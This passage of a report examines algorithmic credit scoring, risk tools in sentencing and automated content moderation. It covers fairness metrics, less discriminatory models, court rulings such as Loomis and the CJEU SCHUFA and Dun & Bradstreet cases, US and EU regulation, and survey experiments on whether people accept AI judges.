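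The likely cause is miscalibration. The platform withheld its own risk score, so Coots and colleagues built a substitute from the same facts. Their model underestimated Black borrowers' risk of default and slightly overestimated women's. The platform's actual prices showed the same pattern. At any given interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men.

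Such errors could arise because the data omit relevant facts, such as whether a borrower has relatives who can help in an emergency. Blattner and Nelson show that noise alone can also produce them. If a group has a higher average risk and its scores are noisy, a larger share of its good scores are due to luck, so the group defaults more often than its scores suggest.

Adding race and sex to the substitute model corrected the errors. It would also have lowered approval rates for Black applicants by 3 percentage points, raised Black borrowers' interest rates by 0.8 points, and raised approval rates for women by 1.5 points. US law forbids such a model because it treats people differently by race and sex. A lender that obeys the law may therefore be unable to charge equally risky people the same price.

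Bartlett and colleagues found that Black borrowers paid too much for mortgages, while this audit found that they paid relatively little for personal loans. The difference probably comes from who bears the risk of default. Misjudging that risk on a guaranteed mortgage hardly affects the lender's costs, so an unexplained price gap is mostly extra profit. When a lender underestimates the risk of an unsecured personal loan, that directly lowers the price it charges.

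The profit test applies only to loans that were made, so a lender that turned away half of its qualified Black applicants at random and gave the others fair terms would pass it.

### Equally accurate models that approve different people

Lenders can often reduce a gap in approvals without using race as an input. In an invented example, two models each approve 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 30 of each model's approved applicants default.

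| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved, of 600 | 420 (70 percent) | 384 (64 percent) |
| Black applicants approved, of 400 | 180 (45 percent) | 216 (54 percent) |

The lender earns about the same with either model, but the second reduces the gap in approval rates from 25 points to 10. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) defines one as an algorithm that can reasonably be expected to be at least as accurate as the original, with a significantly smaller gap in approval rates.

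A simple way to look for one is to train the same kind of model many times on slightly different random samples, measure each version's gap on separate data, and keep the version with the smallest gap. Laufer and colleagues tried this with up to 100 versions on a standard research dataset. The gap on new data shrank, on average, without any loss of performance.

*Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025), from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, describes credit card lenders whose approvals and prices were worse for Black and Hispanic applicants than for White ones. Examiners used freely available software to search for alternatives to the lenders' models, keeping the same type of algorithm. For most of the models they reviewed, they found versions that appeared to reduce the gaps meaningfully while predicting about as well. They told the lenders to run such searches themselves and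 record the results.

Examiners found car lenders using models with more than a thousand inputs. The lenders kept any input that seemed to add accuracy, without checking how much it added or whether it was standing in for race. The CFPB doesn't name the lenders or give figures for the smaller gaps or the change in accuracy. A model with comparable accuracy can still cost a lender money. If an extra 0.1 percent of borrowers defaulted on a million loans like the bus driver's, the cost would be about $7.2 million.

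*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that civil rights law should require lenders to search for less discriminatory models, because rejected applicants are poorly placed to find such models themselves.

A model can perform better on old data and still fail on new applicants. If free to propose any rule, a rejected applicant's lawyers could write one that approves exactly those past customers who repaid and equal shares of each group among recent applicants, but is useless for deciding future applications. Laufer and colleagues conclude that measured results alone can't settle a case and that a court has to judge whether an alternative model is reasonable, for example by asking whether it is much more complex than the original.

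Hindsight can also lead people to blame a lender unfairly for its choice of model. Two models may look identical before launch, and a year later the one the lender didn't choose may turn out to have a smaller gap. The lender then has a good reason to switch.

A model with no gap in approval rates between groups could in theory be as accurate as the models lenders use, although lenders may also say that accuracy requires a gap. Suppose 900 of 1,000 applicants in one group would repay and 800 of 1,000 in another. A perfect model approves exactly these people, which leaves a gap of 10 percentage points. The least damaging way to close the gap is to refuse 100 good customers from the first group. The model then still approves 94 percent of all good customers and nobody who would default, which makes it much more accurate than real credit models. It may not be possible, however, to build a model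 from the available facts that has no gap and matches the accuracy of current ones.

The difficulty of searching is a weaker objection. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the *least* discriminatory model can take an impractical amount of computing, but that a lender with full information could efficiently find one very close to it.

A harder problem is that refused applicants have no repayment records. The second model in the table approves at least 36 Black applicants whom the first refused. A real lender could approve a small random sample of such applicants and see whether they repay, accepting some defaults. The second model also refuses at least 36 White applicants who would otherwise have got a loan, and they may ask why they should lose it to narrow the gap.

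### When is a gap a wrong?

A difference in approval or default rates between groups is weak evidence of discrimination. Suppose a lender knows each applicant's risk of default and approves anyone whose risk is below 10 percent. In one group, half the approved borrowers have a 2 percent risk and half have an 8 percent risk, so 5 percent default. In another group, every approved borrower has an 8 percent risk, so 8 percent default. The default rates differ even though the lender applied the same standard to everyone.

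Researchers often try to solve this by comparing applicants with the same recorded facts. If the lender also used facts the researchers lack, such as bank balances, the researchers may mistake a difference in savings for discrimination or miss discrimination that is there. But if they include every fact the lender used, and the software ignores race, the comparison will always show no effect of race, even for the bank that scored everyone by zip code.

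Most American lenders outside the mortgage market are not allowed to ask about race, so auditors usually guess it from surnames and addresses. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) cites a study of small business loans that estimated the racial gap in approval rates without using self-reported race. The estimated gap was 1.4 percentage points when race was guessed from surnames and addresses, and 2.3 points when it was guessed from images.

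Even perfect loan records would not settle what counts as fair lending. If fairness means charging people according to their true risk, the personal loan platform should have approved fewer Black applicants and charged them more. If it means avoiding unnecessary gaps in access to credit, the platform should have looked for an equally accurate model that approved more Black applicants. A third view is that some of the risk reflects earlier injustice, such as refusals that kept families from building savings or a credit history, and that lenders or the government should bear part of the cost of that risk. Loan records can help estimate what each policy would cost and who would pay.

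## Court rulings and regulation: reasons, responsibility and discrimination

A person who has lost a loan, a social media post or several years of freedom because of a system's error may want to challenge the decision. Her chances depend on what the law lets her find out, whom it lets her hold responsible and which kinds of unequal treatment it forbids.

### Must the person get reasons?

Eric Loomis never learned how COMPAS arrived at his risk scores. Prosecutors in Wisconsin believed he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a police officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. His presentence report included his COMPAS scores, which were high on all three risk scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years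 in prison and five years of supervision.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued on appeal that he couldn't check the accuracy of a score whose formula was a trade secret. He relied on earlier rulings that a court should not sentence someone on information he has had no chance to deny or explain. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected the comparison with those cases because Loomis had the same copy of the report as the sentencing judge, including a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, and could have corrected any mistakes in it.

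This answers only part of his objection. Loomis could check the report's statement that he had 12 earlier arrests, but not whether COMPAS gave those arrests too much weight. His expert witness testified that courts didn't know whether the software compared defendants with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court had refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief.

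The court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS, with limits. They may not use a risk score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. They must also give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Every presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must warn the judge that:

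- the developer has kept the weights and the calculation secret;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high-risk;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin;
- its developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

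A judge who reads these warnings knows to be careful, but still doesn't know how often people with a score of 8 are rearrested, or how wrong the score might be for a black defendant.

The limits are also hard to separate in practice. A judge may consider the score when assessing whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, but for many defendants that assessment determines whether they go to prison. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge said it would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS. If so, the secrecy did Loomis no harm, but the ruling does little to help a defendant whose score affects his sentence, since he can't examine the formula either.

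The bus driver has a clearer right to reasons. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, the rules that implement it, a lender that refuses her must give her the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It generally has 30 days to do this after receiving her completed application. Saying that her score was too low is not enough. But under the official commentary on Regulation B, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. "Length of residence" is an acceptable reason, even though it doesn't tell her whether she has moved too often. According to the commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant.

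The lender also has some choice in how it picks the reasons. Under the commentary, it may compare the applicant with those who barely passed or with all applicants. In this invented example, the two comparisons give different results.

| Factor | Bus driver's points | Average of applicants who barely passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 85 | 80 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 45 | 55 |
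| Card balances | 40 | 50 | 52 |

Her largest shortfall is in payment history when she is compared with applicants who barely passed, and in length of credit history when she is compared with all applicants. The gap is 25 points in each case. Both statements are true, but they would lead her to do different things before applying again. A lender that uses three factors can list them all, but if it used a thousand, the choice of comparison could determine which four she hears about.

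European law goes further. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this phrase in a case about a phone contract costing 10 euros a month. A mobile operator had refused the contract to an Austrian customer, known as CK, after an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet then sent her a score that suggested very good credit and told her it had given certain facts about her equal weight, but neither the score nor this statement explained why the operator had refused her.

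In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that a person has a right to an explanation, in a form she can understand, of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to her data. A complex formula doesn't meet this standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step. For a credit profile, a national court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result. An expert appointed by a Vienna court had instead thought that CK, the person scored in the case, should get the formula, her value for each factor and a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

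Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed a trade secret. The CJEU held that a company in this position must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. It also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied people access whenever a trade secret was at stake. This is the sharpest contrast with Loomis's case, in which no judge ever saw the formula. (The GDPR does not apply to criminal courts, which come under a separate EU directive, so a European defendant couldn't simply rely on this ruling.)

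The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give a "statement of reasons" whenever they remove or restrict a user's content because it is illegal or breaks their rules. The company must identify the law or rule, explain why the content breaks it, and state the facts it relied on. It must also disclose whether it used software to find the content or make the decision, and tell the user how to contest it. If the friendly "cholo" comment had come from a user in Madrid, Meta would have had to explain why the comment broke its rules, not just point to the word. However, the explanation only has to be as specific as is reasonably possible, which leaves room for standard texts when a company removes millions of posts.

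### Is a list of factors a justification?

Most of these explanations describe what influenced a decision. A justification must also show that those influences were good reasons under the norm. Suppose a moderation tool attributes 80 percent of a comment's score to the word "cholo". That may accurately describe how the software scored the comment, but it doesn't address the user's complaint that an affectionate "cholo" doesn't break the rule.

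In lending, a list of factors comes closer to a justification. If the norm is to lend to people who will repay, and missed payments predict default, then "three missed payments" is a relevant reason to refuse someone. The justification is still incomplete unless the lender can show that the factor predicts default and that the law allows its use.

The gap between explaining a score and justifying a decision is wider at sentencing. COMPAS may rate a man as high-risk because he is young and unemployed and has 12 arrests, but those facts don't explain why he deserves two more years. The Wisconsin judges recognized this when they called a risk score "a poor fit" for setting the length of a sentence, because sentencing has purposes other than preventing reoffending.

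Explaining what would have changed the result has similar limits. "With 200 euros more income a month, you would have passed" gives CK something to aim for. "If you were 45 instead of 19, your risk would be low" is equally true of a defendant's score, but he can't act on it and may regard the use of his age as the injustice. According to the CJEU's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable a person both to understand the decision and to challenge it. One well-chosen example could be enough for CK to understand the decision, but to challenge it she may also need to know about a factor that the example leaves out, such as her address.

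The Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring a justification, because platforms have to connect the facts to a rule. But a language model can write an explanation of that kind for almost any decision, and OpenAI warns that its moderation models' written reasoning can contain invented content. A fluent statement of reasons may therefore be a poor record of why the software removed a post.

### Who made the decision?

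A lender refused a loan to a German woman, known as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the loan decisions.

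The CJEU (2023) held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU wanted to close a gap in which nobody would have to explain the refusal. SCHUFA could say that it had not made the decision, and the lender generally couldn't explain the score because it didn't have the formula.

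The GDPR prohibits, in principle, decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorizes them, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to have a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision. The CJEU left it to the German court to decide whether German law provided a valid exception for SCHUFA.

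The doubtful step in the CJEU's ruling was treating a score as a decision. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal commentary, nobody disputed that refusing credit is the kind of decision the GDPR covers, or that SCHUFA produces its scores automatically. The CJEU relied on the German court's account of how banks behave, so the same score might count as a decision for one SCHUFA customer and only as information for another.

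A high refusal rate among applicants with low scores does not by itself show that a lender relies strongly on the score. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of 100 such applicants, but 80 of those 95 also had incomes below the bank's own minimum. The bank would have refused those 80 anyway, so the score was decisive for only 15. A court would also need to know how the bank treats people with a low score and a sufficient income.

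American judges face the same difficulty. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result in Loomis's case and wrote separately to stress that a judge may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. She thought the main opinion had blurred the two words. The distinction makes sense in principle, because the judge has to remain the one who decides. But it depends on the judge's own account of how much the score mattered, and people are not always good at knowing this. In Dane County, researchers could measure the influence of risk scores only because they had a comparison group of cases in which the judge saw no score.

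Under the Digital Services Act, a platform may let software make the first decision to remove a post. If the user complains, qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform may not make that decision solely by automated means.

However, the Act does not specify how much the staff have to do. A reviewer who has ten seconds and sees the message "violation, 97 percent" may simply confirm it. Regulators can't tell from the platform's overturn rate whether this is happening, but they could investigate by planting complaints with known answers, or by hiding the software's verdict from some reviewers and comparing their decisions with those of reviewers who saw it.

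The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 divides responsibility between the company that develops a system and the organization that uses it. It classifies software that evaluates people's creditworthiness or sets their credit scores as "high-risk", except for software that detects financial fraud. The high-risk class also includes tools that help courts research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case, and a program that recommends a sentence to a judge is such a tool. Certain tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending are also high-risk. The class does not include ordinary content moderation.

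High-risk systems are legal, but their developers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. The organizations that use these systems must assign competent staff to oversee them. A person significantly affected by a decision can ask the organization to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right would help where a human makes the final decision, because the GDPR's rules on automated decisions may not apply there.

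These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements for these uses to December 2, 2027. The delay doesn't affect the GDPR, so SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet still have to comply with the two CJEU rulings.

### What counts as discrimination?

In January 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told credit card lenders to search for models that were about as accurate but less discriminatory. In April 2026, it published a rule under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not require this search.

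For nearly 50 years, Regulation B recognized an "effects test", which allowed disparate impact claims even if the lender had not meant to discriminate. The CFPB's new rule removes the test and states that ECOA does not provide for it. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026. It followed an executive order in which President Trump told federal agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of disparate impact, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB finalizes rule to revise fair lending enforcement* (2026).

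As quoted by the National Law Review (2026), the rule still prohibits neutral criteria that serve as proxies for a protected trait if the lender designed or applied them with the intention of helping or harming people because of that trait. The bank described earlier, which scores people by zip code to avoid black customers, would still break the rule. A second bank could use the identical model because addresses are easy to collect. It would refuse the same people, but under the CFPB's reading it would not be discriminating. An investigator couldn't tell the two banks apart from loan records or paired-case tests, and would need evidence of intention, such as internal emails.

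The CFPB argues mainly from the wording of the statute. ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits, and the CFPB reads this as a ban on treating people differently because of them. It says that earlier support for the effects test came from legislative history and had no basis in the text. The most important comparison is with the Fair Housing Act. In 2015 the US Supreme Court held that this law covers disparate impact, partly because it forbids anyone to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, a phrase about results. ECOA has no such phrase. According to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* (2026), the agency also noted that the Supreme Court has not held disparate-impact claims to be available under all antidiscrimination laws.

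The CFPB also argues that a lender that fears a disparate-impact claim may start to balance race against other factors, which could violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. This worry has some substance. A lender that chooses between two equally accurate models by comparing their racial gaps is taking race into account, and choosing the model with the smaller gap means refusing some White applicants whom the other would have approved. But both models ignore each applicant's race, and the lender had to choose one of them anyway. It is far from obvious that this choice treats any individual applicant differently because of race.

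Supporters also expect practical benefits. An article for financial firms on Mondaq (2026) argues that lenders can now deploy advanced models with more confidence and plan around clearer standards. Lenders do gain certainty, since they could previously face scrutiny even if they had not intended to discriminate. The article's claim that lenders can now concentrate on "actual discriminatory outcomes" is less convincing, because disparate impact was the part of the law concerned with outcomes, and what remains is mostly about intentions.

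Critics say the rule removes the protection best suited to software, because a model has no prejudice to uncover and its developers may not know which of a thousand inputs stands in for race. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release about a lawsuit against the rule, quotes Odette Williamson of the National Consumer Law Center, who says that credit discrimination persists, "sometimes in new and disguised ways". The release also cites higher mortgage refusal rates for applicants of color with similar credit scores and incomes, and a Black-White gap in home ownership of 30 percentage points. The refusal rates are relevant, though differences the researchers couldn't see may explain some of the disparity. The ownership gap has many causes besides lenders' decisions, so it is weak evidence about whether credit models discriminate.

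The critics also oppose two other changes in the rule. The ban on discouraging people from applying because of race or another protected trait now covers only words and images, and no longer covers business decisions such as where to open branches. This affects evidence as well as access, because people who never apply don't appear in a lender's records. For-profit lenders also may no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide eligibility for special credit programs, which ECOA allows for people who would otherwise struggle to get a loan.

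### A standard that moves while the model stays the same

According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading. Federal courts have not had to defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law since 2024, so they will have to decide for themselves what "on the basis of" means. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community developers filed the suit described in the press release, in a federal court in Massachusetts.

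*FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026. The Fair Housing Act still allows such claims over mortgages and other loans secured by a home. The federal housing department has proposed repealing its regulation on them, but it can't overturn the Supreme Court's decision that the Act allows them.

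State laws also remain in force. New Jersey recently adopted rules that expressly apply disparate impact to lending. Mondaq lists Massachusetts, California, New York and Illinois among the states whose officials may still pursue such cases. The table shows whether an unintended gap between groups can be illegal if the lender cannot sufficiently justify it.

| Law | Bus driver's personal loan | Mortgage |
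|---|---|---|
| ECOA, as the CFPB read it before July 21, 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| ECOA, as the CFPB has read it since | No | No |
| Fair Housing Act | Does not apply | Yes |
| New Jersey law | Yes | Yes |

In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced that Earnest, a student loan company, would pay $2.5 million in a settlement. She alleged that its underwriting model had used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that the company had failed to test its models for such effects. A college's default rate may help predict whether an applicant will repay, but a lender that uses it judges applicants partly by whether others from their college repaid. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether the model was illegal.

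Suppose a lender has used one unchanged model for personal loans since 2024, with a gap in approvals that a better model could have narrowed. In 2025, CFPB examiners could have told the lender to look for that better model. After July 21, 2026, they had no basis for this under the agency's own rule, though New Jersey officials still had one. If a federal court strikes the rule down, the model could again be open to challenge nationwide, although ECOA protects lenders for what they did in good faith under a regulation that a court later overturns. The lender could not have learned from an audit of the software whether it was complying with the law, because the model's error rates and approval gap would have been the same throughout.

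## Studies of whether people accept a machine's judgment

A court's software can be legal and accurate and still seem unfair to the public. This matters because people obey the law partly out of a belief that its procedures are fair, as Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) explain in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*. Researchers usually study such attitudes with vignette experiments, in which people read a short story about a decision and rate it. The researchers vary details of the story, such as whether a judge or an algorithm decided.

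### Human and AI judges

In the stories written by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, a 25-year-old called John Smith always loses. Depending on the story, he is refused a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudged lens, kept in jail until his trial for marijuana possession, or given the maximum of 15 years for manslaughter after he waves a gun at a bank teller, who dies of a heart attack. The stories also differed in whether John had a hearing and whether anyone could follow the reasoning behind the decision. Each of 1,710 Americans read one version and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the procedure was fair.

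Ratings were 0.47 points lower on average when an algorithm decided. The researchers had thought the gap might be larger for sentencing, which involves judging blame, but it did not differ significantly between the stories. The type of case mattered more than whether a human or an algorithm decided. A human's refusal of the camera refund was rated 3.6 on average, while an algorithm's 15-year prison sentence was rated 4.4. Readers may have sided with John about the camera.

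In a larger experiment, 5,086 people read only the bail story, and the gap was 0.58 points. The averages below are calculated from the researchers' regression results.

| Who decided on bail | No hearing | Hearing | Reasoning hard to follow | Reasoning easy to follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judge | 4.59 | 4.95 | 4.60 | 4.94 |
| Algorithm | 4.08 | 4.30 | 4.06 | 4.32 |

A hearing and clear reasoning each added about 0.3 points, whether a judge or an algorithm decided. An algorithm with both therefore scored about as well as a judge with neither, which the researchers call "algorithmic offsetting". But when both held a hearing, the judge still scored 0.65 points higher. Offsetting is most relevant where people currently get no hearing, as in the Utah counties where judges set bail from paper files.

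The stories also described the algorithm as able to use the hearing to evaluate John's credibility and emotions. A court that bought such software would have to find out whether it could do this.

Readers who doubted the algorithm mostly doubted its competence. In a statistical analysis of the bail experiment, beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29 percent of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27 percent. Beliefs about whether the decision-maker understood John's perspective accounted for 12 percent, and beliefs about whether John had a chance to make his case for only 2 percent. The doubts about competence are surprising because the stories described both the judges and the algorithm as highly accurate. The percentages are less certain than the gap, since the analysis assumes that nothing else affects both sets of answers. That assumption could be wrong if, for example, people who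 dislike computers give an algorithm low marks on every question.

### Adding a human to the decision

Most courts that use software leave the final decision to a judge. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, with 7,651 participants in two experiments on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants rated a decision by an algorithm alone as less fair than one by a human. The gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and made the final decision.

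The human-AI fairness gap disappeared even when the human barely looked at the case. The study included both thorough and brief human reviews, according to *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, NJB's notice for a seminar on the research. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which a token human reviewer makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable. The public might not notice if the human intervention that European law guarantees in some automated decisions became a formality.

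Adding a judge fully reassured White and conservative participants but only partly reassured Black liberals, possibly because it reassures only people who trust judges.

In a smaller experiment with similar results, *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) told 264 people that a legal decision came from a human, an AI or both together. Participants rated the AI's decisions as significantly less fair than the human ones, and the joint decisions as about as fair as the human ones. If the groups were about equal in size, each had fewer than 100 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference between human and joint decisions.

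### Explaining a refusal

For loans, the main question has been whether an explanation makes a refusal seem fairer. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, 2018) ran three studies using stories about automated decisions, including a refused personal loan, a refused promotion and a frozen bank account. They asked participants about aspects of justice such as whether the procedure was sound, whether the person deserved the outcome, and whether the explanation was adequate.

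The explanations came in four styles. An explanation of the bus driver's refusal could list how much each fact counted for or against her, give a change that would have reversed the result, describe the past customer most like her, or give statistics for people in her age group or another category.

The style of explanation mattered mainly when participants saw several styles. When they saw the same style each time, differences between the stories obscured any effect. A real applicant gets only one letter, so a lender that shows customers four drafts and adopts the favorite may find that it makes little difference. Better wording also can't answer the objection, raised by some participants, that the whole approach judges a person by generalizing from others or, in the words of the paper's title, reduces them to a percentage.

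Explanations had a clearer effect in a German experiment on decisions by public authorities. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people stories about a university application, a daycare place and a refugee's request to move. Some participants saw no reasons for the decision, some were told only that it followed the applicable regulations, some saw the general criteria, and some saw how the criteria applied to the applicant.

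Participants rated decisions as fairer when they came with reasons specific to the person than when they came with general criteria or no reasons. Specific reasons raised the ratings of automated decisions more than those of human ones, which narrowed the gap and in some cases effectively closed it. This supports laws that require more than a standard text. But the researchers wrote the reasons instead of taking them from a working system, so the experiment measured how people react to good reasons and did not test whether software can supply true ones.

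### Who should decide about posts?

Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) compared four ways of moderating Facebook in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*. American Facebook users saw contentious posts, each with a randomly chosen decision attributed to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. They answered questions adapted from research on public support for courts, about trust, neutrality and whether the decision-maker should have this power at all.

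Participants saw expert panels as more legitimate than either juries or algorithms. The researchers had expected juries to do well because jurors are independent of the company and represent its users. Many participants thought algorithms were impartial but wanted people to oversee them. A platform that adopts the simulated juries described earlier may therefore gain less public support than it hopes.

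How legitimate participants rated a decision depended more on whether they agreed with it than on who made it. If a post divides users evenly, half of them will dislike the result under any procedure. A platform could also make its moderation look more legitimate by following the majority's taste. If most users enjoy insults aimed at a minority, leaving the insults up could improve the ratings even though it breaks the platform's own rule.

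### How judges use AI

Surveys of professionals ask about actual behavior instead of imagined cases. In 2023, UNESCO surveyed more than 500 "judicial operators" in 96 countries, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems by Judiciary* (2024). UNESCO's *Draft Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2024) reports that 44 percent used tools such as ChatGPT for work, but only 9 percent said their organization had issued guidelines or provided training. According to the United Nations Development Programme, 73 percent wanted mandatory regulation. FAIR-PReSONS, a project on AI in the justice system, notes that respondents included prosecutors and lawyers, so the 44 percent does not describe judges alone.

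A newer survey covers only judges. In December 2025, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues wrote to a random sample of 502 US federal judges, and 112 replied (*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, 2026). Just over 60 percent of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22 percent used one weekly or daily. The most common use was legal research, reported by 30 percent. The headline of Northwestern Engineering's news article on the survey, *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026), fits the share who had ever used AI in their work better than the share who used it weekly or daily.

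Of the 502 judges sampled, only 112 replied, which creates the same problem as missing loan outcomes. Among those who replied, 69 had used AI. The share in the whole sample would be 14 percent if none of the other 390 had used it and 91 percent if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but judges interested in AI may well have been more willing to answer.

A third of the judges allowed or encouraged their staff to use AI, a fifth prohibited it, and 24 percent had no official policy. Nearly half said their court administration had not offered training. The judges were almost evenly divided between optimism and concern about AI in the judiciary.

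According to these figures, many judges accept AI as a research tool, but a judge who uses it to find precedents may still refuse to let it suggest a sentence.

### What the ratings measure

A fairness rating measures what people think of a procedure. It can't show whether the decisions are accurate, because readers have no way to check them. Pan and colleagues also distinguish perceived legitimacy, which a survey can measure, from legitimacy as a justified claim to authority. The public can accept a court that convicts innocent people, or reject one that treats everyone properly.

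Someone who has lost a real case may judge it differently from someone who reads about a hypothetical one for a few minutes. A defendant facing 15 years may care much more about being heard, or only about the sentence. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that field surveys of affected people would be more realistic, but by using stories they could test explanations that hardly any company was using yet. A court that tried a new procedure on randomly chosen cases could survey the defendants themselves.

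Attitudes may also change as people get used to the technology. The two bail and sentencing experiments in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* took place in 2020 and 2021, and Pan and colleagues published their results in April 2022, all before ChatGPT was released. The 2026 experiments show that people still doubt AI judges, but not whether those doubts have grown or shrunk. If the doubts are mainly about accuracy, as the bail experiment suggests, good test results could reduce them and a well-publicized wrongful detention could increase them. Henning and Langenbach also cite studies in which participants favored automated decisions over human ones in traffic control, university admissions and law enforcement.

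### Does a human have to judge?

Some people would object to a machine judge even if it were accurate and popular. Sonali Chakravarti, a professor of government who studies juries, argued in 2026 that punishing someone requires people who feel the weight of possibly hurting an innocent person and take responsibility for the verdict. Software can estimate how uncertain the evidence is, but jurors also have to work out what their doubt means, such as whether to keep talking or whether the prosecution has failed to prove its case. When a verdict must be unanimous, all the jurors share responsibility for it.

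Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia discuss the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who thought that courts are distinctive because they let the people affected present evidence and arguments for a decision in their favor. If a machine can't respond to reasons, it can't give a defendant a trial in this sense, however well it predicts the sentence a judge would choose.

The argument from responsibility has to hold even if machines make fewer mistakes than people. Suppose juries wrongly convict 20 people in every 1,000 trials and a machine would wrongly convict 10. Keeping juries would then send ten more innocent people to prison for every 1,000 trials. A defender of juries could reply that a state has no right to punish anyone, even the guilty, unless some person is willing to answer for the punishment. Surveys can't settle whether that principle justifies ten more wrongful convictions, because that is a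 moral question.

The opposing view compares machines with real human judges. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, whom Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia quote, says the test is whether AI judges are "at least as fair as human judges", not whether they are perfect. Human judges can be tired, hurried or prejudiced, and can hide their real reasons even from themselves. In 1977 the human rights scholar Anthony D'Amato expected computers to give the same result on the same facts regardless of race or wealth, unless someone programmed them to be biased. He was too optimistic, since language models in the Chinese sentencing test gave different sentences when irrelevant details changed, such as the judge's savings. But researchers found this by running the same cases thousands of times, and they can't test a human judge that way.

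This advantage exists only if outsiders can run such tests, and Eric Loomis could not run them on COMPAS. A secret system with no human responsible for it would have the weaknesses of both sides' proposals.

The case for a human judge is weakest for the first decision on a social media post. A contractor with ten seconds per post has no time to consider how serious the decision is, and a consistent machine may serve users better if they have a real chance to appeal to a person. In lending, an applicant needs somebody who can correct a mistake and a company that she can hold responsible, but neither requires a loan officer to make the original decision. The case is much stronger at sentencing, because the judge is condemning a person as well as predicting what he will do. But it only supports having a judge who has read the file and can defend the sentence, not one who just signs the software's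 recommendation.

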